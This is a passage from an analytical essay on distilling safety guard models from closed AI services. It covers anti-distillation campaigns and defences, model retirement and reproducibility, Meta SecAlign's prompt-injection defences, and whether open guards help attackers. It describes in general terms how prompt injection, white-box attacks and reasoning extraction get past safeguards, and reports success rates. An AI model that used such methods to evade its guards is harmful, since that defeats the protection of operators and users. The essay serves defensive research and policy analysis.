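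Developers distill from closed models more freely than the terms suggest. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a developer of the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, describes distillation from closed services as a long-standing grey area. Ai2 distilled Olmo, one of the most open language models, from a mix of open and closed models. According to the same essay, Nvidia's Nemotron models come largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Elon Musk's company xAI distilled from OpenAI's models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about this in court, Musk began his answer by describing what AI companies generally do.

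This kind of tolerance is useful, but a team that relies on it cannot tell in advance which projects a provider will ignore. It can also end, as it did in 2026 when the providers stopped tolerating large-scale collection.

### Campaigns that resemble labelling jobs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to them "with high confidence", based on network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. Toner carefully describes the exchanges as interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts.

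Of the three campaigns, MiniMax's accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot's for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek's for over 150,000. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Other companies have described similar activity. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. Google called it intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that began in early July and targeted the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

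Several of the safety projects described earlier were about as large as the smaller campaigns:

| Project | Requests or labelled items |
|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues' comments, labelled by GPT-5.2 | 25,974 |
| WildGuard training set, labelled mostly by GPT-4 | 86,759 |
| Campaign against Gemini | Over 100,000 |
| GuardReasoner's explanations, written by GPT-4o | About 127,000 |
| DeepSeek's campaign against Claude | Over 150,000 |
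| Moonshot's campaign against Claude | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax's campaign against Claude | Over 13 million |

Volume alone therefore cannot distinguish a safety project from an attack. According to Anthropic, the hallmarks of an attack are a large volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content valuable for training a model. A labelling job has all three, because it sends the same policy with every message, asks for the same narrow skill each time, and exists to produce training data.

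Looking at each account separately makes the problem worse, because the campaigns against Claude averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, whereas an honest team might send 100,000 requests from one. A limit on requests per account would stop the honest team long before it hindered the campaigns. False identities, shared payment methods and coordination across accounts do distinguish the campaigns from honest teams. In one case, a reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. A team that uses one account in its own name and tells the provider what it is doing is much more likely to be recognised as harmless.

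DeepSeek's campaign also included something close to safety distillation. Anthropic observed requests for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, and it thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was distilling a kind of moderation, using the same technique that would copy refusals to help with fraud but applying it to a different policy. This is a problem for any rule that would exempt distillation simply because the resulting model restricts what it will discuss.

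### Defences and their measured effects

The companies have concentrated on protecting reasoning traces, the part of a model's output that distillers want most. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese financial news report by 许, gives figures from Anthropic's own tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. OpenAI found a difference in the same direction for defensive security work. Anthropic's two scores don't show how much of the student's skill came from Claude, because that would require a comparison with the student before distillation.

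Guard builders lose much less when the reasoning is hidden, since reasoning improved Sreedhar and colleagues' guard by a few points at best. Closed services still return the label, which is most of what a guard builder needs. Hiding the reasoning therefore hinders a rival developer far more than it hinders the charity.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the reduction is in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so any distillers who have learned to evade detection would make the reduction look larger than it is.

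According to 许, Anthropic's system has three layers: it restricts who can reuse a model's stored reasoning and how, classifiers block attempts to extract that reasoning, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, but only if the safeguard that blocked them wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

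An error rate of 0.1% on a job of 100,000 labels would mean at most 100 wrongly blocked requests, which would cost about 27 cents at GPT-6.1-Sol's prices. But that rate is an average over all customers, and the rate for unusual ones can be much higher. Anthropic's detectors look for requests that seem designed to collect reasoning as training data. Requests from a team that wants an explanation with every label, as Liu and colleagues did for GuardReasoner, might fit that description. If the classifier wrongly flags one of them as an attack, it may well flag the next thousand too. The team's whole account would then face the tighter limits on repeated attempts.

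OpenAI published its own account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November 2026. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (DoNews, 2026), which adds that OpenAI used six attacking models. OpenAI has also banned between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

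These are large improvements against the attacks that OpenAI tried, but people who design new attacks in response to the defences may do better than six models did in a test. Even a rate of 0.9% might be enough for some purposes if a distiller could keep trying, because 100,000 attempts would yield 900 traces, and 500 were nearly enough for Sreedhar and colleagues' guard. The account bans matter because they limit how many attempts anyone gets.

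Research offers only qualified support for such defences. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) altered a teacher's written reasoning so that students learned less from it. In one test, this cut a student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%, but the researcher who presented the paper in a talk was sure that people could circumvent the method.

A defence that makes the teacher's answers worse for training would be a particular problem for honest distillers. OpenAI's terms allow customers to train a private classifier on its models' answers, but those customers could not easily tell if the answers had been spoiled. Anthropic wrote in February that it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for illicit distillation without harming legitimate customers. Whether a company building a guard model counts as a legitimate customer again depends on the terms.

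The defences also cost the companies money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue, on traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. It wants other developers to adopt similar measures, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. If other developers agree, a safety team that runs into trouble with one provider will have fewer closed models to turn to.

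### Lost safeguards and hidden reasoning

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a distilled copy is unlikely to keep the original's protections. Claude may refuse to help with a biological weapon, but a student model trained on its answers to scientific questions can pick up the knowledge without learning to refuse. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu, which now trades as Z.AI, of distilling the cybersecurity abilities of leading US models. Zhipu is also one of the two publishers of the risk framework for open-weight models by Tse, Galeev and colleagues.

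Zhang and colleagues tried to copy a teacher's caution and still made two of three students less safe, so a distiller who doesn't try should expect to lose more safety. But a distiller can add refusal training and a guard afterwards. Whether the copy has safeguards therefore depends largely on whether its maker wants them. If the maker publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards anyway, so the greater danger is the spread of the capability itself.

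The argument is weak against an open guard model and stronger against an open model that learns to find software flaws. Provider terms do not make this distinction. OpenAI's exception applies only to classifiers that stay private, so it covers a private classifier for advertising but not a public one that detects threats.

O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning from users because they pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. He accepts that written reasoning is not always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. An operator who cannot see it may notice the problem only when the agent takes a destructive action.

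The same objection applies to safety research. ReasoningShield, a guard that checks the written reasoning of other models, can check a closed model only if the provider shows that reasoning. An outside auditor who receives a summary has to trust it, and it may omit the sentence the auditor needed. The provider can still monitor the full reasoning, and may sometimes do so better than a customer would, but that does not help an auditor whose job is to check the provider.

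Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes smaller burdens on developers. Customers receive Claude's stored reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message so that the model can continue from it. On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the service now returns an error if a customer's software has changed the earlier part of the conversation. On four slightly older models, this applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Many programs make such changes for innocent reasons, such as summarising the beginning of a long conversation to shorten it. Their developers can drop the stored reasoning, but the model may then produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

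On several models, only the account that created a piece of Claude's reasoning, or a linked account, can now have Claude read it. Anthropic gives a privacy reason as well as a commercial one, because reasoning can contain personal information and the rule protects it if a transcript leaks. Under this rule, an auditor who receives another team's transcript can still continue the conversation, but Claude will not have its earlier reasoning and may behave differently.

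Tighter identity checks affect many of the people who do safety research. In February Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had most often exploited these to set up fraudulent accounts. That was reasonable, but university groups and small security firms are the kinds of organisation most likely to build an open guard. They are also the least likely to have a contract manager at Anthropic who can correct a mistake.

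### Action by the US government

US policymakers mostly discuss distillation as part of competition with China. CNAS groups it with industrial espionage and efforts to close the gap in computing power. Maldonado recounts in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that in early 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) cites a memorandum the White House issued in April as one of several signs that US leaders consider distillation a serious threat.

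The companies want the government to go further. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called on Congress to pass legislation and strengthen export controls. Anthropic argues that distillation makes restrictions on advanced chips more important, since copying a model at this scale requires a lot of computing power. It adds that people who see China's rapid progress as proof that chip controls have failed overlook how much of that progress came from American models.

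Sokhansanj urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. That is a fair request, because the number of exchanges indicates how hard the distillers tried, but not how much better their models became. Whether or not a restriction slows anyone in China, it also has drawbacks, some of which would affect researchers who have no part in that competition.

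Whether a law covered open guards would depend largely on how it defined the offence, and the companies' definitions differ. Anthropic's October statement describes distillation attacks as covert and industrial in scale, which excludes a charity that uses one account under its own name. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as any systematic use of a model's answers or reasoning, without permission, to build or improve a different model. That definition doesn't require concealment or competition, so it would arguably cover a published guard trained on 100,000 OpenAI labels without OpenAI's permission.

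The Frontier Model Forum says it does not want to discourage legitimate uses of frontier models, including authorised distillation, but this does not help a safety team without authorisation. Under present contracts, such a team can argue that its guard does not compete with the teacher. A law that banned all unauthorised distillation would remove that argument, and the team would then need either an exemption for safety work or the model owner's consent.

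## Can others reproduce the result?

Reproducing a distilled model can mean rerunning the finished student, retraining it from the teacher's saved labels, or regenerating those labels by querying the teacher again. Open weights make rerunning possible. Retraining also requires the labels and the training code, and regenerating the labels requires the teacher, which the provider of a closed model can change or withdraw.

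### Rerunning, retraining and regenerating

If the charity in the forum example publishes its guard's weights, anyone with the prompt format, the decision threshold and the test messages can test the guard years later and should get nearly the same scores. A student model trained inside a closed service may not stay available for testing. OpenAI, for example, shuts down customers' fine-tuned models on the same schedule as the models they were built from.

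Retraining gives a slightly different student each time, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. A number called a seed fixes those choices. In the o1-mini experiment, Zhang and colleagues reported a small rise in Llama's unsafe answers, but it came from one training run. The three others ended at 11.7%, 11.9% and 12.0%, below the starting point of 12.5%, so someone who retrained the model once could easily have seen a small improvement. Gemma's result is much more reliable, because even the lowest of its five runs ended at 18.8%, far above where it started.

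Regenerating the labels tests whether they depended on something the team did not record, such as a manual correction. Anyone can do this if the teacher has open weights, as Llama Guard 3 does. Researchers who doubt the labels need to regenerate them, but this is unnecessary for an operator who only wants a working guard.

### Retired teachers

Nobody can now put Zhang and colleagues' 28,190 prompts to their teacher again. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed o1-mini on 27 October 2025, along with its older moderation models. It recommended o4-mini as a replacement, then scheduled that model's removal for 23 October 2026. Other closed models used in safety distillation have gone or will soon go. These dates are for the last version of each:

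| Closed model | Use | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Teacher in the multilingual refusal experiment | 27 October 2025 |
| GPT-4 | Most labels in the WildGuard training set | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | GuardReasoner's explanations, and judge in the refusal experiment | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | GLiGuard's harm categories | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | Labels for the German comments | None announced |

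OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by arranging dedicated capacity.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 uses of particular models in 5,242 medical research papers. For 41.6% of these uses, the model had been retired before publication or was due to be retired within two years of it. That figure is already too low, because the study treated GPT-4o, which accounted for about 15% of the uses, as having no retirement date. The study also used a version of GPT-4o to extract the model names, and OpenAI will withdraw that version from its own service in January.

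Model retirement is only one obstacle to reproducing results. The 2025 paper *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* examined 69 studies and judged only five fit for an attempt at reproduction. It partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none. The causes included missing instructions and broken code, and better records could have prevented some of the failures.

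### Changes under the same name

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored text for toxicity since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 140 used it to measure online discussion, filter training data or grade language models.

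Jigsaw retrained its toxicity model and did not let users keep using an old version. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. Training a student model on the old scores would have given it about twice as many toxic examples from those prompts as training it on the new ones.

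That measurement is three years old, and OpenAI now offers dated versions of many models, which makes silent changes easier to avoid. A model can still change silently when users call it by an undated name. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's free moderation service has an undated name that always leads to the latest model.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to use any version of Perspective to score a new text or recheck an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed record for comparison. They advise against using the archive as a standard for new work because it also preserves the tool's errors. In one earlier test, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10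 and the same insult in English 0.97.

Some projects trained a classifier on Perspective's scores and then tested it against Perspective, which made these errors harder to notice. Jigsaw published more about its tool than most companies do, so other closed classifiers may have similar faults that outsiders cannot document.

### Different answers to the same request

Even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, repeatedly sent identical requests to eight open-weight models on a commercial service, asking each to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. Across two lists from the same model, an average of 39% to 96% of the distinct items appeared in both, depending on the model. In 72% of the combinations of prompt and model, the lists did not all match.

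A label leaves less room for variation than a list, but some borderline messages will still get different labels when the request is repeated. If a teacher model calls a message a threat 70% of the time and allows it the other 30%, the labels from two separate requests will agree only 58% of the time. Running a test several times helps show how much this variation matters. Waibl and colleagues ran their moderation tests five times and gave a 95% interval for every rate.

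The service Sarkar used withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks. Anyone with the weights can run those models elsewhere, but not in the original setup. Another model, from DeepSeek, had failed in all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later suspected that a time limit in the study's own software had caused the failures, but could not check because the service had withdrawn that model too.

### New refusals

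A newer version of a teacher model may also refuse to label prompts that an earlier version labelled. The closed models that Liu and colleagues tried as classifiers refused at very different rates, but that comparison does not measure the effect of adding a safeguard to one model. Measuring it would require sending that model the same prompts before and after the change. If a replacement for o1-mini refused even 5% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts, about 1,400 answers would be missing, probably including many to the most harmful prompts.

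A team can still repeat the experiment with another teacher. If the students again become less safe, that supports the finding more strongly than an exact repetition would, because the finding no longer depends on one model. If they do not, the team cannot tell whether the new teacher caused the different result or the original result was a fluke.

### Closed models as judges

Many projects also depend on a closed model to grade the student's answers. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with people on 300 answers from the fine-tuned students. People labeled 136 answers unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150, a gap the paper gives as 4.6%.

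This is a difference between totals, so it does not show how often the judge was wrong about individual answers. GPT-4o might have disagreed with people about only 14 answers, calling each one unsafe when people called it safe. Or it might have wrongly called 40 answers unsafe and 26 safe, which gives the same gap of 14 but with 66 disagreements. The sample was also unusual, because GPT-4o called half of it unsafe, compared with 8% to 22% of the same students' answers in the full test.

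The effect on a measured change depends on whether the judge makes the same errors before and after training. If it is always 4.6 points too harsh, the errors cancel out. If they do not cancel, they can reverse a small change but not a large one:

| Error in GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers | Llama's change (reported as +1.4 points) | Gemma's change (reported as +16.6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same before and after training | +1.4 | +16.6 |
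| 4.6 points too high after training only | −3.2 | +12.0 |
| 4.6 points too low before, 4.6 too high after | −7.8 | +7.4 |

Gemma becomes less safe in every row, while Llama becomes safer in two of the three. The judge's errors could easily differ before and after training, because training changes the style and length of a student's answers. The human check included no answers from before training, so it cannot show whether they do. Qwen's average rise of 2.9 points is also smaller than 4.6. The rise was statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance, not for bias in the judge.

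Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 3,150 answers from Llama. Claude labelled 1.9 percentage points more of them unsafe than GPT-4o did, a larger difference than Llama's reported rise. Human graders differed from GPT-4o in the other direction, labelling fewer answers unsafe. Some of the largest disagreements between the two models were in Swahili, where GPT-4o labelled 94 answers invalid and Claude labelled 71.

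Once GPT-4o is no longer available, nobody will be able to grade a new student model with the original judge. If the old students' answers were saved, another judge could regrade them together with the new student's. An open-weight judge would be easier to keep, but people would still need to check its grades.

### Meta SecAlign and the case for open defences

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meta SecAlign* that research on defences needs open models. Commercial developers had trained their models to resist injection but kept the data, code and weights private, so outsiders could not compare new defences fairly with those models or test the models with attacks that require the weights.

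The team, from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, released the training code and defended versions of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The undefended Llama models wrote the example answers for training, using a public set of instructions, so others can regenerate them without a closed model. Training the smaller model takes less than an hour on eight processors. But GPT-4o judged some of the tests, so the evaluation still partly depends on a closed model.

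The team's later results support its argument. On one benchmark, standard attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.5% of the time, while an attack that used the model's weights succeeded 47.1% of the time. Researchers without the weights could not have run that attack, and the standard attacks alone would have made the defence look almost complete.

Open weights do not guarantee a useful comparison, though. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested the smaller defended model on 40 harmless tasks. That model completed no more than the undefended Llama, which completed only two. No injection succeeded against either model, but models that can barely use their tools are hard to misdirect, whether or not they are defended. The researchers left the smaller defended model out of their main comparison.

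A newer defence, *SecPO* (2026), comes with a public training set, so others can retrain a model without generating new attacks. Two of SecPO's authors also worked on Meta SecAlign, so the paper is only weak evidence that outsiders are building on that release.

Companies can also build good defences in private. In one test of agents, prompt injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 1.9% against the larger Meta SecAlign model. In a test of simpler tasks, however, they succeeded 52.6% of the time against GPT-5 and 4.0% against Meta SecAlign. Progress therefore doesn't require open models, but open models let outsiders test how well a defence holds up against an attacker who has studied it closely, and they give real attackers the same access.

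### What to publish

A repeatable release contains more than weights:

| Item | What it lets others do | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's dated version and the dates of the requests | Identify the source of the labels | Provider offers only an undated name |
| Full prompts, including the policy | Put the same questions to another teacher | Private or harmful messages |
| Raw answers, including refusals and errors | Retrain the student or try other filters | Provider's terms, harmful content |
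| Filters and a record of what they removed | Check how filtering affected the result | Examples may be harmful |
| Training code, settings, base model and seeds | Retrain the student | Base model's licence |
| Frozen test set with human labels, and the judge's version, prompt and verdicts | Test new students in the same way | Harmful content, or developers training on the test |

Raw answers are especially valuable because they let others check an analysis after the model is no longer available. Sarkar re-examined seven of the study's claims and assumptions without taking new measurements, and only one remained strongly supported. Running several seeds is better than running one, as the Llama results show.

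Freezing the test set keeps results comparable over time. In the 2025 version of the Meta SecAlign paper, injections succeeded against GPT-4o 14.8% of the time on one benchmark. In a later version, the rate was 37.4%. The set of attacks had changed between versions, so the increase does not show that GPT-4o became weaker.

Some of this material cannot be fully public. A provider's terms may restrict sharing labels, and the charity's messages may identify its users. Waibl and colleagues put their datasets behind an access check, and the most sensitive one contains harmful answers. Hartmann and colleagues published scores and record identifiers without the texts, which limits the spread of abuse but leaves some scores useless if the original posts disappear.

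Access conditions also limit who can reproduce a result. Users must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation to download the smaller Meta SecAlign model, according to the same team's *Meta-SecAlign-8B*. The download contains only a low-rank adapter, so they also need the original Llama model and the modified prompt format. A team that cannot publish its labels could share them privately with an independent group, which could retrain the student and report whether the result holds.

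## Do open safety tools, or the methods that make them, help attackers?

If the charity publishes its guard, a man who wants to post threats can download the same files as the forums trying to stop him. A complete release contains the guard's weights, the harmful messages in its training set and a description of the training method. The weights could help him find messages that the guard misses, and the training set may contain material that is dangerous in itself. People can also use the method to train a model for purposes unrelated to protection.

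### Krueger's objection to open guards

David Krueger, a professor of AI safety at the Montreal research institute Mila, said that making safety classifiers open "can help attackers as well as defenders", because it becomes easier to develop ways past them and similar safeguards. Nolan (2025) reported his objection in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, about a week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model that applies its operator's policy.

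The objection applies to attackers who can't remove the guard. Someone who runs an assistant on his own laptop can just delete it. A bank customer who wants the bank's assistant to help him with fraud can't touch the bank's guard, but if its weights are public, he can study a copy at home for months without the bank knowing. With a closed guard, he would have to send every attempt through a service that keeps records and can shut his account. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, flaws in AI models in general are harder to find through a closed service because the provider controls and monitors its use.

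Access to a model's weights can help attackers a great deal. In the Meta SecAlign tests, an attack that used the larger defended model's weights succeeded far more often than standard attacks did. But that was a chat model trained to resist injected instructions, and there is less evidence about guard models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on open models and found only "some evidence" that access to a model's guardrails makes attacks more successful.

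Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, discuss the older case of Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so that they could learn how to detect it. The researchers found that someone with access to the detector could produce fake articles that were harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many of the new ones. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to release a detector freely, though it also suggests that a defender can recover by retraining.

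Other experts whom Nolan interviewed thought the release was worthwhile anyway. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers will succeed with or without the weights, so developers may as well have tools that stop less determined people. He said that he and his colleagues had accidentally found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

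Nolan's article does not describe the test behind that figure, and a closed guard can do much better than the figure suggests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's guard cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic adds that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, so Trager is probably right about the most determined attackers. But his argument leaves out people of middling skill. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who can apply knowledge they could not have discovered themselves. A published guard adds little for experts who can already get past it or for people who have never run a model. Those in between gain the most, and their number is hard to estimate.

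### A defence without a key

Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography since 1883, holds that a defence should remain secure even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. On this view, a guard that fails once it is published was already insecure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to machine learning and advises researchers to test every defence against an attacker with complete knowledge of it. A defence that withstands such an attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't follow.

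The principle that designers should not rely on secrecy is a good rule for testing guards, but a weaker argument for publishing them. It does not imply that secrecy is worthless when a defence is already known to be imperfect.

An encryption method can be published safely because only the key has to stay secret. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and its owner can replace it quickly. A guard model has no separate key, because its ability to tell a threat from a joke is spread through its weights. Anyone who has the weights therefore has the whole defence.

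A small guard's weights would make a poor key. Carlini and colleagues say that a legitimate secret should generally be easy to replace, and that outsiders should not be able to extract it by querying the system. The charity could retrain the guard for a few hundred dollars, but the new guard would probably make many of the old one's mistakes because it would learn from similar examples. Extraction is an even bigger problem. Distillation works because a model's answers reveal much of what it has learned, so any closed guard that answers queries is vulnerable to copying.

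*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) similarly concludes that hiding a model gives limited protection, because an insider can leak it and outsiders can train a substitute from its answers. Hiding a model may protect it somewhat better now that providers look for suspicious patterns of requests and ban accounts in large numbers, but it still mainly makes an attack slower and more expensive.

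An open student may also reveal weaknesses in its closed teacher. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that weaknesses carry over more readily between models that represent text similarly, and that distillation makes a student more similar to its teacher. The study used chat models, so the effect may be smaller for a guard that has learned only one-word labels. Any harm would fall on the teacher's owner, who may have had no say in the student's release.

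Supporters of open guards often compare them with open-source software, in which many readers find flaws and the developers fix them. Zingg and colleagues give four reasons why the comparison fails for language models:

- Outsiders cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data and training code.
- Developers have no cheap and reliable way to repair a flaw, short of training again.
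- Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep the flawed version.
- Nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code.

They conclude that openness currently favours the attacker in attacks on a model's safeguards. But two of their reasons are weaker for a guard. An attacker can keep using an old chat model that he runs himself, whereas the bank decides when to replace its guard. Retraining a small guard also costs far less than retraining a frontier model, although the retrained guard may catch only the messages that testers found and still miss similar ones.

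This gives some support to Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, who told Nolan that sharing defences may cause "short-term pain" but leads to robust ones in the long term. For defences to become robust, someone has to collect the weaknesses that testers find, retrain the guard and persuade operators to install the new version. Operators have to be persuaded because a downloaded guard stays the same until they replace it, whereas a closed service can update its guard for every customer at once.

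### What an operator can keep private

Publishing a guard does not publish the whole system around it. OpenAI says that developers decide how, if at all, to use gpt-oss-safeguard's conclusions. The bank's attacker may therefore have the bank's guard without knowing its policy, its threshold or what happens after a message is flagged. None of these is as good as a key:

| Private item | Can the operator replace it quickly? | Can outsiders infer it from the system's decisions? |
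|---|---|---|
| Encryption key, for comparison | Yes | No, if the cipher is sound |
| Weights of a closed guard | Only in part, because a retrained guard may repeat old mistakes | Largely |
| Detailed policy | Yes | In outline |
| Decision threshold | Yes | Roughly |
| Extra checks | Depends on the check | With more difficulty |

A secret policy hurts honest users, who need to know the rules to follow them and to appeal when the guard is wrong. A forum can reasonably publish its rules but keep private the longer working version, which includes examples and borderline cases. Keeping the threshold secret adds little protection, since a threshold with two decimal places has only about a hundred possible values. Operators can also hide the guard's score, so that users learn only whether a message went through. Papernot suggests that a system withhold low-confidence predictions, which makes an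 attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

Extra layers are more useful, provided that they fail on different messages. Suppose that two guards each miss 10% of disguised harmful requests. If the misses are independent, only 1% of those requests get past both guards. If the guards miss exactly the same requests, the full 10% get through. In general, the share is

$$P = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

where $m$ is the miss rate of each guard and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With $m = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, $P$ is 5.5%, so the second guard catches less than half of what the first one misses. It also adds false alarms. If each guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the software blocks anything that either one flags, the pair may block up to 2%.

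This arithmetic probably overstates the defender's protection, because an attacker searches for a disguised request that gets past both guards and then reuses it, rather than sending a random sample. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that layers that fail in the same ways add no protection, so a technique that fails in unusual ways is especially valuable.

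Open guards may share failures because some of them learned from the same data. GLiGuard, GuardReasoner and the HarmAug student all trained on the WildGuard data, for which GPT-4 supplied most of the labels. An operator who runs two of them therefore still relies largely on GPT-4's judgment. A second layer of a different kind, such as a limit on repeated attempts, a check of the account's history or a person who reviews unusual cases, is less likely to repeat the first layer's mistakes.

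Independence is also hard to achieve on purpose. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that applies to guards, choosing a more capable second guard may not make the pair's errors more independent.

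### One guard in many places

When many operators use the same guard, an attacker who gets past it once may be able to get past it everywhere. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes measuring this danger by the number of distinct attacks needed to compromise every model in a pool, and reports increasing evidence that models share weaknesses. For example, an attacker might need only one attack to compromise two hundred forums that share a guard, rather than the many that unrelated guards might require.

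The danger can arise even if every forum makes a sensible choice. A well-tested shared guard will often be better than anything a small forum could make with $610 and a few weeks of work. Each forum then gains by adopting it, but the same attack can work on all of them. Openness adds to the danger because a free guard spreads easily and attackers can study its weights. A closed moderation service with thousands of customers is also a monoculture, but its owner can watch for attacks and change the guard for everyone.

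In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question the general case against relying on one algorithm and warn against drawing conclusions from a quick analogy with farming. They consider decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and doubt that using a single algorithm makes the same person more likely to be rejected everywhere. Raghavan's view carries some weight because he co-wrote an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of monoculture.

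Their argument applies to false alarms. If a popular guard mistakes a woman's dialect for abuse, every forum that uses it might block her, but switching to many different guards would not necessarily protect her, because they might share the mistake. The argument is weaker against the security worry, because an attacker may search for an error in one guard and then exploit it everywhere that guard is used, which job applicants don't usually do with hiring algorithms.

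A shared guard could also spread one company's idea of safety. Nolan quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who worries that industry-wide adoption of OpenAI's standards would entrench a single perspective. This is a stronger objection to a guard with fixed categories than to gpt-oss-safeguard, whose operators write their own policies. But if a policy bans harassment without defining it, the guard will still rely on the meaning it learned from OpenAI's training.

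### Harmful examples in the training data

Published training data is very useful to defenders, who can use it to retrain a guard for another policy, check the teacher's labels and see which kinds of harm have few examples. Attackers can look for the same gaps, which Zingg and colleagues list as one way open data may help attacks. Defenders can fill a gap by adding examples and retraining the guard, but only after they notice it.

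A guard's training data is more dangerous if it contains answers to harmful requests as well as the requests themselves. Asking how to make a poison doesn't teach anyone to make it, but a complete answer might. A guard that checks only users' messages can train on requests alone, while one that checks the main model's responses also needs examples of harmful responses, which may contain usable instructions.

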